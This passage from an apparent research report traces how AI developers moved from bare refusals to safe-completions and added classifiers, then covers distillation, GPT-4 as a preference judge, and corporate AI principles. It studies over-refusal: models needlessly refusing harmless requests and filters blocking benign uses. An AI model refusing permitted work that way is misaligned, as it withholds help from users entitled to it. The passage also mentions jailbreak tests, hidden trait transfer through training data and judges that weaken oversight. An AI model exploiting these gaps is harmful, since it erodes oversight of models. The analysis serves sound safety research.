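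That last gain is less impressive than it looks, because the grading instructions give a flat refusal the lowest possible mark for helpfulness. A model that declines politely and suggests an alternative will therefore beat one that just declines, almost by definition. Better evidence comes from human reviewers, who compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completions version's answers safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completions answer more helpful 53 per cent of the time, and the refusal-trained answer more helpful 30 per cent of the time.

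The new method also made failures less serious, with reviewers rating a third fewer of its answers clearly unsafe. In one category of the controlled test, however, the safe-completions version did slightly worse. It gave a few more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues thought these were probably less severe. The loophole left by multiplying the scores could be the cause, but the experiment can't confirm that.

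The differences were larger when products were compared. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Among unsafe answers to prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to safe-completions.

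OpenAI designed the method, wrote the policy and ran the tests, so an outside replication would be valuable. Because the tests used finished models, they can't show whether safe-completions persist through later training any better than refusals do.

### Filters around the model

A developer can also put separate software between the model and its users. An input classifier checks each request and can block it before the model replies, while an output classifier checks the reply. Neither relies on the model refusing, so an attacker who gets past the model's training still has to get past the classifiers.

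Bai and colleagues tried a simple input filter in 2022. It recorded the model's activations for ordinary requests for help and measured how far a new request lay from them. For a single activation, the basic score is

((x − μ) / σ)²

where x is the new request's value, μ is the average for ordinary requests and σ is their typical spread. If μ is 10 and σ is 2, a request at 11 scores 0.25 and a request at 16 scores 9. The full method does this for thousands of activations at once and allows for the connections between them.

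A refined version that used no harmful examples scored a random red-teaming request higher than a random ordinary one about 85 per cent of the time. With ten harmful examples, this rose to 94 per cent. The result was promising for a method that took so little effort, but a filter with that accuracy would still have blocked many legitimate requests.

Even a good classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests will block 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. About 91 per cent of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless. A developer who has trained a model not to refuse harmless requests can reintroduce the problem by adding such a filter.

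Anthropic said the classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, would still block some benign or borderline uses out of caution, though they made fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch. The limits can also depend on the specific task. Claude Opus 5's safeguards let users look for security flaws in source code, which helps people protect their own software, but block searching for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers do more often.

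### What developers use in 2026

Refusal is now one part of a larger system. OpenAI describes its approach as combining trained refusals, classifiers and later searches for misuse. The main safety metric in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with its strongest public model, is the "safe completion rate", the share of answers and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. A chart in the report shows that Astra is both safer on harmful requests and more helpful on legitimate ones than its predecessors.

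OpenAI still uses the older measure, how often a model refuses to give unsafe help, in tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. On a set about cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test uses attackers that adapt over several turns, and is scored on whether the answers could meaningfully help someone do harm.

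What a model refuses now also depends on the user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can apply stricter limits to users the company has flagged as high risk and has separate limits for users under 18. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did, which is closer to the hostage-negotiation approach that Bai and colleagues wanted.

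### Why refusal lasted

Refusals are easy to recognise, which makes them easier to train and test. Cui and colleagues found that searching for typical refusal phrases gave nearly the same refusal rates as a review by GPT-4, with differences of 2.4 and 1.2 per cent for the two models checked. By contrast, deciding whether a partial answer about chemistry is safe takes an expert, or a model with an expert's knowledge.

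Tests built around refusal can also penalise alternatives to refusing. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used an automatic classifier to count refusals of 100 harmful prompts. Anthropic's models often directed the user to sources of support without giving harmful help, but the classifier counted these replies as engaging with the request. XSTest does the opposite on safe questions, counting an answer that offers only alternatives as a full refusal. A model trained to redirect users could therefore score as less safe on one test and less helpful on the other.

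Public criticism affects developers, but it doesn't always favour refusal. A company can more easily defend a model that declined to discuss weapons than one that gave a careful partial answer and misjudged it. Yet Meta dropped Llama 2's default instructions after Röttger's team and others criticised the model's needless refusals. The same team criticised Mistral's model for refusing too little, and Mistral soon offered safety instructions for it. Both companies responded quickly, but in opposite directions, so concern for reputation alone can't have kept refusal in place.

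### The case for a plain refusal

A flat refusal may be the best response to the most serious requests. A partial answer is safe only if the model can tell which details to leave out, and it is most likely to get this wrong in specialised fields such as virology, where a mistake could be catastrophic. Someone with bad intentions could also combine harmless-looking answers from many conversations. A firm rule leaves attackers less room to negotiate and is easier for outsiders to check.

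OpenAI kept a version of this rule. Under its policy, the model should refuse if a user states a clear intention to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. The rule is weaker for dual-use subjects, because researchers and students ask most of the questions it would block, and an attacker can hide their purpose.

### Whether refusal was a mistake

Developers adopted refusal before anyone had properly compared it with other safe replies. Anthropic's 2022 experiment showed that some harmlessness training was much better than none, but OpenAI didn't publish a controlled comparison of refusal with an alternative until more than three years later. Other developers didn't necessarily copy Anthropic. OpenAI found that an early version of GPT-4 answered dangerous requests, so it trained later versions to refuse, as almost any company with a public product would have done. The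 need to make public products safe explains why models decline some requests, but not why they declined so many harmless ones.

A developer that moves away from refusal needs new policies, new training data and better graders, and shared tests slightly penalize it for being different. But the developer gets most of the benefit itself, because its customers receive more useful answers whatever its competitors do, so refusal was never locked in.

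It is hard to say whether developers passed over a better option that they could have used. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues described a better alternative to bare refusals, explained why their data couldn't teach it and told others how to collect better data. Continuing to reward bare refusals after that is the closest thing to an avoidable error in the history of preference training. The full remedy, safe-completions, was probably still out of reach. Yuan and colleagues consider the old policy appropriate for GPT-4 in 2023 because safe-completions need a model that can reason about the consequences of its answer. They have an interest in defending their employer's earlier choice, but the models of 2022 did struggle with much simpler judgements.

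Once models could do this, the default changed fairly quickly. By February 2025 Anthropic was training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer answers that were within its policy and more helpful, and OpenAI built safe-completions into GPT-5 that August. Both companies still train their models to decline openly malicious requests, where a refusal does very little harm to legitimate users.

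## Open recipes, shared datasets and training on other models' outputs

Few developers can afford the experiments that led OpenAI and Anthropic to change how their models refuse. Most instead learn from the leading laboratories by following published methods, reusing released data or training on the outputs of other companies' models (distillation). Developers can read a published method and decide which parts to keep, but borrowed data and outputs are riskier because they carry preferences that developers may not notice.

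### Meta's recipe and Anthropic's data

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 2 in July 2023 with an unusually full account of its post-training. Meta trained the model on about 27,500 example answers, collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons and ran five rounds of RLHF. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims conflicted, as Anthropic had also found.

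Anthropic put its comparisons online in 2022, and Meta added them to its training data. Meta therefore trained Llama 2's safety reward model partly on Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, which contained few good answers to harmful requests. Anthropic's data may have contributed to Llama 2's needless refusals, but it was probably not the main cause, because Meta's own comparisons far outnumbered Anthropic's.

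Other developers could copy Meta's method but not its data, which Meta kept private. The RLHF Book puts the budget for such data at roughly $100,000 to $1 million. Open projects could not pay that much, so most of them relied on example answers alone.

### Learning from ChatGPT's answers

Example answers were cheap because OpenAI's models could write them. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used 175 human-written tasks to prompt an OpenAI model for 52,000 more, with answers, for less than $500. They trained Meta's smallest LLaMA model on the results to make Alpaca. Another group released Vicuna the same month, after training it on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through the browser extension ShareGPT. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs to build competing models, which was one reason Stanford restricted Alpaca to non-commercial use.

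In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of data. The models learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy. Crowdworkers rated their answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but on tasks that the data didn't cover well, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT.

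That result is now partly out of date. In early 2025 DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1, and they became much better at mathematics. R1's answers included its reasoning, so they offered more to learn from than ChatGPT's short replies.

### GPT-4 as the judge

Open projects still needed preference data, and GPT-4 could supply it more cheaply than people could. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023; not the Cui who led OR-Bench) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including 20,000 from ShareGPT. For each prompt, they had four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, each write an answer. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The pool included GPT-4 itself, as well as Alpaca and Vicuna, which were trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

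To check GPT-4 as a judge, three students compared 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. A second check was less reassuring, because GPT-4 gave the team's own models a win rate 11 points lower than human judges did on one test and almost 15 points higher on another. These differences largely cancelled out, so its average over three tests, 67.3 per cent, was close to the human judges' 64.3 per cent.

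Cui and colleagues also trained a reward model on these scores, using the same loss and training settings that Meta had used for Llama 2. Because Meta had published this recipe, they could use it without copying Meta's data.

### How a judge's taste passes down

Hugging Face made UltraFeedback well known with a small chat model. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained the base model Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO) using UltraFeedback. DPO needs pairs of answers, so for each prompt they marked the answer with GPT-4's highest average score as "chosen" and one of the other three, picked at random, as "rejected".

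This step can magnify a small bias. Suppose a careful judge would give four answers average scores of 4.5, 4.25, 3.5 and 3, and the second answer is the longest. A judge that favours length might add a point to the second answer on two of the four scales, raising its average to 4.75. The second answer then becomes the chosen one, and the best answer can only appear as the rejected one. DPO doesn't use the scores, so a small difference between them counts as much as a large one. Over tens of thousands of pairs, the new model would learn to write longer answers even though nobody had asked for them. Cui and colleagues acknowledged that model judges can favour length and certain styles.

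Zephyr took a few hours to train on 16 processors. It scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 6.86. This was impressive for a model a tenth of the size, but GPT-4 produced both the MT-Bench scores and the judgments used to train Zephyr. Zephyr was much weaker than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding.

The Zephyr project included no safety training. Tunstall and colleagues said they had not considered whether Zephyr produced harmful outputs, and Cui and colleagues had not set out to include safety conversations in UltraFeedback. The Hugging Face team called itself H4, for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy". It had clearly borrowed the first three words from Anthropic, but its work on Zephyr dealt mainly with helpfulness.

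Later research supports the idea that models trained on UltraFeedback learn GPT-4's preferences. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared several preference datasets and found that UltraFeedback gave the best overall results. The researchers also split its answers by the strength of the models that wrote them and trained on 10,000 prompts from each group. Answers from weak and strong models gave similar results, so GPT-4's choices seemed to matter more than the quality of the answers. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training on the dataset as distillation from stronger models, since no person supplies the feedback.

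Researchers have continued to use UltraFeedback, sometimes without GPT-4's ratings. *AIR* (2025) reused its prompts, while *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) relabelled its pairs with PairRM, a ranking model anyone can download. But *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still used the pairs made for Zephyr, along with OpenAI's Reddit summaries from 2020. Reusing old data makes sense in research because it allows a fair comparison with earlier methods, but it also means that GPT-4's ratings from 2023 were still shaping experimental models in 2026.

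### Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, went further than Zephyr by publishing a full post-training recipe. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) came with its data, code and tests, and described methods that hadn't worked. Ai2 applied UltraFeedback's procedure to new prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and included answers from its own model so that training could correct that model's mistakes.

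Ai2 built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, so it can be compared with the chat models Meta made from the same starting point. The version with 70 billion parameters averaged 76.2 on Ai2's tests, compared with 74.1 for Meta's chat version. Ai2 had used most of these tests to guide development, which may have helped its model, but its openly documented recipe still roughly matched the work of a much larger company.

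Ai2 also reported scores after each stage of training for its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters.

| Stage | Average | Mathematics (MATH) | Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 77.5 | 63.4 | 30.4 |
| DPO on preference pairs | 79.6 | 59.9 | 49.8 |
| Verifiable rewards | 80.7 | 67.3 | 51.4 |

Preference training raised the score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, by 19 points and lowered the mathematics score by 3.5. Language models both labelled the preference data and graded AlpacaEval, so some of the gain may reflect similarities in how they judge answers. Training with verifiable rewards more than recovered the loss in mathematics.

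The open recipe also made later improvements easier to isolate. According to the RLHF Book, Ai2 raised the average score of the small model OLMoE from 35 to 48 mainly by changing its post-training. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the book, worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 3, but anyone with enough computing power can check Ai2's results.

### How quickly DPO spread

Shared recipes could entrench the first method everyone copies, or they could speed up its replacement, because one improvement to a common library reaches all its users. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a good test of which happens. The DPO paper came out in May 2023, and by August Hugging Face's free post-training library, TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), included the method. But the RLHF Book reports that no clearly influential model used it until the autumn.

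Zephyr and Ai2's Tülu 2 succeeded with DPO by using a lower learning rate than earlier attempts had. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. Zephyr's was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a fortieth of the rate used to train it on example answers. Hugging Face published its settings and code in a guide called the alignment handbook, so other developers didn't have to work them out again. Lambert recalls that Christopher Manning, one of DPO's inventors, thanked him for "saving DPO".

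DPO spread quickly after that. Mistral used it for its Mixtral chat model by the end of 2023, and Meta switched to it for Llama 3 in 2024. Large companies with their own engineers didn't need Hugging Face's library, so their choice of DPO is better evidence of its merit than its popularity among small projects is.

GRPO, a simpler form of reinforcement learning, followed a similar course. DeepSeek published it in February 2024, but TRL added it only in January 2025, around the time DeepSeek's R1 made the method famous. In both cases other developers waited for a successful model before adopting the method. A shared library then made adoption faster, but it didn't help developers predict which of the many published methods would work.

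Open recipes also narrowed what researchers tried. The RLHF Book describes 2024 as a year of "never-ending variants" on DPO, when open projects had run out of knowledge and resources. Reports from Meta and Nvidia that year hinted that large companies were using longer and more complicated procedures. Researchers could test a small change to DPO in a few hours with free code and data, but a multi-stage procedure would have taken far more time and money, even if it seemed likely to bring a larger gain.

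### Habits that models inherit

Some habits that models pick up from other models' outputs are easy to notice. Tunstall and colleagues found that an early version of Zephyr began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. These phrases came from the GPT-3.5 conversations in its training data. Once the researchers noticed the problem, they could easily fix it by filtering out such replies. They also corrected faulty capitalisation in about 5 per cent of the data.

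Another visible sign of training on other models' outputs is a model misidentifying itself. When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it often called itself ChatGPT. *Distillation Quantification for Large Language Models* (Lee et al., 2025) used adversarial prompts to look for such errors and also measured how closely models' answers resembled GPT's. Most of the well-known models tested showed strong signs of distillation, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. Base models showed stronger signs than post-trained ones.

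That last finding complicates the explanation, because the web is full of ChatGPT conversations and a base model could learn from them to call itself ChatGPT without its developer ever sending a request to OpenAI. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) alleges that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed customers the replies. If so, some replies in which "Kimi" called itself Claude may also have been written by Claude.

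Other traits can pass from model to model without a visible trace in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers from the output, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect generally vanished when the two had different base models, so it can't explain how GPT-4's habits might reach Mistral's or Meta's models. It matters more to companies that distil their own large models into smaller ones, which is common practice.

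Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. Distillation might be one reason, as might shared web text or especially tempting wrong answers.

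This similarity can distort developers' tests. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A developer that trains on GPT-4's judgments and then tests with GPT-4 may therefore overestimate its progress. Training with a different evaluator that disagreed with GPT-4 for good reasons could produce a better model that scores worse on the same test.

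### The disputes of 2026

American companies began to treat distillation by Chinese competitors as a security threat. OpenAI told a congressional committee in a February 2026 letter that Chinese developers were now combining synthetic data with preference training, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

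By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, almost 3,000 times the 52,000 examples used to train Alpaca. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

Some of the alleged traffic used Claude as a judge, much as UltraFeedback had used GPT-4. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, so that Claude served as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic later accused Zhipu and Xiaomi of using Claude to judge outputs too. If these claims are true, Claude's judgments may be shaping Chinese models as GPT-4's shaped Zephyr, though outsiders can't inspect the data.

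Outsiders can't examine the account records Anthropic used to identify the laboratories, and Anthropic competes with those laboratories and supports restrictions on selling them chips. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which calls distillation the core of six companies' development strategy. But the advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions. Neither account shows how much of any Chinese model's ability came from copying.

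China has rejected the claims, and American laboratories may also be copying Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper report that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, generated early training data with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Anthropic also says Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a model distilled from it. But in the 2023 imitation study, models trained on ChatGPT's conversations also picked up its avoidance of toxic text. The difference probably comes from the training data. General conversations include polite refusals and careful wording, while the campaigns Anthropic describes mostly targeted coding and reasoning, where a model rarely needs to refuse. Training on a model's answers also can't copy classifiers that run outside it. A developer can therefore copy an assistant's skills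 and leave out most of its protections, perhaps without intending to.

This route may be narrowing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data taken by around 90 to 99 per cent. Laboratories can still buy transcripts, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, from resellers that record their customers' conversations. Such purchases are harder to detect.

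### Easy to replace, hard to see

Open developers adopted UltraFeedback before anyone had compared it broadly with other preference data. The comparison that favoured it came out in June 2024, eight months after Zephyr, so it is evidence of the dataset's quality but can't explain why developers adopted it. Price explains more of that adoption. Human comparisons were a known and perhaps better alternative, but most open projects couldn't afford them, so choosing GPT-4 as the judge wasn't an avoidable error.

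These projects were not locked in either. A developer can relabel the old prompts with another judge or, as Ai2 did, generate new answers and score them. The main disadvantage that depends on other people is that results are no longer comparable with earlier research, which matters to academics but much less to a company selling a model. Methods changed even faster, with DPO and then verifiable rewards entering open recipes within about 18 months.

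Developers can replace an inherited habit only if they know about it. Zephyr's stock phrases were obvious, but a slight preference for long or confident answers can look like quality, especially to a judge with the same preference. Open data at least lets researchers trace such a preference to its source.

Closed laboratories' methods are much harder to trace. Lambert and colleagues found in November 2024 that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, had released its post-training data. Chalkidis found that companies describe how people compare answers but say little about how they choose prompts or filter the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still resemble one another because they borrowed from the same early papers, and how much because each has since tested the borrowed methods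 and found good reason to keep them.

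## Statements of AI principles and the theory of why organisations grow alike

A company can try a borrowed training method on its own models and drop it if it doesn't help. A statement of AI principles, in which an organisation promises that its AI will be fair, safe or transparent, is harder to test because nobody has agreed how to judge whether it works. Yet OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all had one by 2019, as did a Finnish bank, several telephone companies and many governments. If organisations ever adopt things mainly because others have them, AI principles are a likely example.

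### Why organisations copy one another

The best-known theory of how this happens comes from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. Max Weber had expected the search for efficiency to push organisations into the same bureaucratic form. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), DiMaggio and Powell observed that organisations kept growing more alike after bureaucracy had spread almost everywhere, and argued that efficiency explained only part of this. They looked at whole fields, each made up of rival producers and their suppliers, customers and regulators. The field of advanced AI would include chip makers, cloud companies and outside evaluators as well as developers.

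Organisations can become alike by competing for the same customers. DiMaggio and Powell were more interested in what they called institutional isomorphism, which Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism*, a podcast's guide to their article, describes as growing alike for the sake of legitimacy or political power, whatever the effect on performance. They identified three pressures behind it:

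- Coercive pressure comes from the law and from organisations that a company depends on, such as a major customer. It includes persuasion and invitations as well as orders.
- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. When managers can't tell what works, copying a respected rival is cheap and easy to defend.
- Normative pressure comes from the professions. People who trained on similar courses and move between the same employers tend to regard the same solutions as the proper ones.

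DiMaggio and Powell drew twelve predictions from this, several of which fit AI developers closely. They expected organisations to become more alike if they depend on the same few sources of money, deal heavily with the state, or recruit people with similar academic credentials. They also expected organisations to copy successful rivals more when their goals are ambiguous or nobody is sure which methods produce which results. A field should converge faster when there are few organisational models to copy.

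Isomorphism is the name of a result, so saying that developers share a practice "because of isomorphism" does not explain why they share it. An explanation has to show how the practice spread from one company to the next.

Two other sociologists, John Meyer and Brian Rowan, had asked in 1977 what happens inside an organisation that adopts a practice to look legitimate. Customers can inspect a factory's goods, so the factory succeeds or fails largely by their quality. A school's results are harder to judge, so it relies more on having what people expect of a school, such as certified teachers and an approved curriculum. These features often fit badly with the daily work. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations cope by decoupling, which means formally adopting a practice without changing the daily work to match. They expected such organisations to keep their goals vague and discourage close inspection,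 because precise goals or inspection would expose the gap.

Decoupling doesn't require dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan thought staff often work hard to make a formal commitment mean something, and they took no position on whether decoupling did more harm than good. Applied to AI, their theory predicts that companies' principles will be more alike than the work those principles are supposed to govern.

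### What 84 statements agreed on

*Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of ethics guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), contains the best early count of these documents. The researchers found 84, of which 88 per cent were released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18, and most of the rest came from universities, international bodies, charities and professional associations. The researchers sorted the contents into eleven principles.

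| Principle | Documents, out of 84 | Some of the ideas counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explainability, disclosure, communication |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Equality, non-discrimination, remedy, access |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | Personal information |
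| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | Well-being, peace, the common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | Social security, cohesion |

Five principles appeared in more than half of the documents, but none appeared in all of them. Jobin and colleagues called this an emerging convergence, but much of the agreement was only in wording. Promises to explain automated decisions and promises to publish source code both counted as support for transparency, although a company could easily do one without the other. Some documents called for disclosure of a system's limitations, and others for disclosure of investments in AI. Most presented transparency as a way to reduce harm, while some justified it for legal reasons or as a way to win trust.

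The recommendations also varied by source. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. An audit lets an outsider find problems, whereas a technical solution usually leaves the company in charge, so each group may have interpreted "transparency" in the way that suited it. This explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

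The convergence was also less global than it looked. The United States and Britain produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. The documents' authors mostly worked in rich countries and could read one another's drafts, so their agreement is weaker evidence of independent conclusions than agreement among separate communities would be.

### From principles to products

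To find out what such commitments change, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 engineers, researchers, product managers and others in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. The title of their paper, *Minimum Viable Ethics*, plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release.

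The interviewees had made real progress in establishing procedures. They had added ethics checks to the product release process, written standard documentation and built tools that other teams could reuse. But Ahlawat and colleagues found "significant decoupling" between these practices and changes in the products. Ethics staff had no authority over products and relied on senior managers' support. They also found it hard to persuade teams with deadlines to take speculative harms seriously.

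Ethics staff could persuade product teams by arguing that a regulator would soon require a change, or that a problem was a defect in the product. Issues that fitted neither description were much harder to raise. For example, if a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, an ethics specialist can present this as both a legal risk and a fault in the tool. Neither argument helps much if the specialist worries that nobody should automate hiring decisions at all.

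Ahlawat and colleagues review other research with similar findings. Bogdana Rakova's team found weak, unaccountable decision-making and haphazard choices about which ethics projects to pursue. Sanna Ali's team also described a gap between companies' AI principles and their products. Wesley Deng's team found ethics staff "piggybacking" on procedures that already had some force, such as by adding a fairness checklist to the privacy review. Some engineers altered their systems to fit a fairness toolkit's measurements when those measurements didn't apply, which is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by ceremony.

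Interviews can show how decoupling happens but are a poor measure of how common it is. People whose job is to argue for changes may remember their defeats better than their successes, and the product managers who turned them down might have had sound reasons. The interviewees also came from technology companies in general, so the findings may not apply to the few laboratories that build the most advanced models, some of which have safety staff with more influence.

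A specific promise is harder to decouple from practice than a vague one, but a company can withdraw it. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed that list in February 2025 but kept its commitments to broad aims, which were much easier to reconcile with new business.

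### The Dumfries House Principles

Companies were still endorsing new principles eight years after Google's statement. In September 2026 King Charles III brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland. The meeting led to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, an organiser of conferences on transatlantic relations, published on 4 December. Governments, universities and civil society groups also helped to draft them.

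LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in naming Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, and says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. An Associated Press report, WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, says only that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the publication. Attending would be a weaker commitment than signing, though the practical difference may be small for a document of this kind.

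The Paraguayan newspaper report ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) lists all ten. In summary:

1. AI is an essential driver of human progress.
2. Caution with the most advanced systems is common sense, so developers should rigorously test capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm.
3. AI should serve people and the environment.
4. Power over AI brings responsibility, and those who hold it must answer for its use.
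5. Humans must remain responsible for fundamental decisions, such as whether to kill, to convict or to deny medical care.
6. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, without manipulation or deception.
8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly, taking account of natural resources.
9. AI should widen opportunities for satisfying work that contributes to human dignity.
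10. AI should extend the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people.

Most of this would have looked familiar in 2019, but the environment appears twice and dignity once, even though each was in only about a sixth of the documents that Jobin and colleagues collected. Privacy, which was in more than half, isn't among the ten. The Associated Press links the King's interest in AI to his long campaign to protect the environment, so the host's priorities probably explain the emphasis on nature better than anything the companies had discovered about AI.

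The fifth principle is fairly specific about which decisions need a responsible human, but the second leaves open which tests count as rigorous, who judges the results and what a developer should do with a model that fails. Meyer and Rowan would have expected this vagueness. A more charitable explanation is that rivals, governments and charities could only agree on broad wording, and the drafters did say they were offering a framework of values, not prescribing a system of regulation. Nobody can yet know whether the principles will change any product.

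### How the pressures reach AI developers

A king's invitation is only the mildest form of what DiMaggio and Powell call coercive pressure. The White House has applied stronger pressure. In September 2026 leading developers agreed to its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and according to LaCasse a White House task force has since set deadlines. It expects each company to have an internal safety team and a partnership with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and an independent compliance committee by 31 January 2027. Companies that comply will have similar departments, set up within weeks of one another, regardless of what each would have chosen alone.

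This is the best-documented of the three pressures, although nobody has said what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. It should also provide a test of decoupling, because companies that adopt safety structures mainly for show should try to limit what outside evaluators can see. If evaluators had enough access to delay a release, that would be good evidence that the new structures were not mainly for show.

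AI companies also depend on some of the same investors. Microsoft and Nvidia have both put money into OpenAI, and in November 2025 they announced investments in Anthropic, which Google and Amazon already backed. According to the theory, companies with the same backers will grow alike. It is unclear whether these investors have ever asked for a particular safety practice, and they might care much more about revenue. Large business customers may be a stronger influence, because a bank that buys from two AI companies can send both the same questionnaire about risk, but this is a guess.

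Staff move between developers. Jan Leike worked on the 2017 paper on human preferences while at DeepMind, later helped to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and joined Anthropic in 2024. John Schulman, who led the development of the PPO algorithm at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic the same year and to Thinking Machines in 2025. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center. Its evaluations team, which later became the independent organisation METR, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. Christiano then joined the US government's AI Safety Institute. A few people have therefore carried the same ideas into rival companies, an evaluator and a public agency.

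Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety together, and its members can compare practices there. Evaluators who work with several companies can also recommend to one what they have seen at another.

These contacts are easier to document than their effects. Researchers took their knowledge of RLHF to new employers, but it is less clear that they also took a format for company principles. Staff movement can even make companies less alike. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its direction, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) cites safety researchers at several laboratories who said they left because products came before safety. People who leave for such reasons may want their next employer to work differently.

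Evidence for mimetic pressure is thinnest because it depends on motive, and similar wording can show that a company copied a rival without showing why. Uncertainty is high, since nobody can yet prove that a method will keep a much more capable model safe. But companies that copy a rival seldom say so, and are even less likely to say they did it because they couldn't tell what worked.

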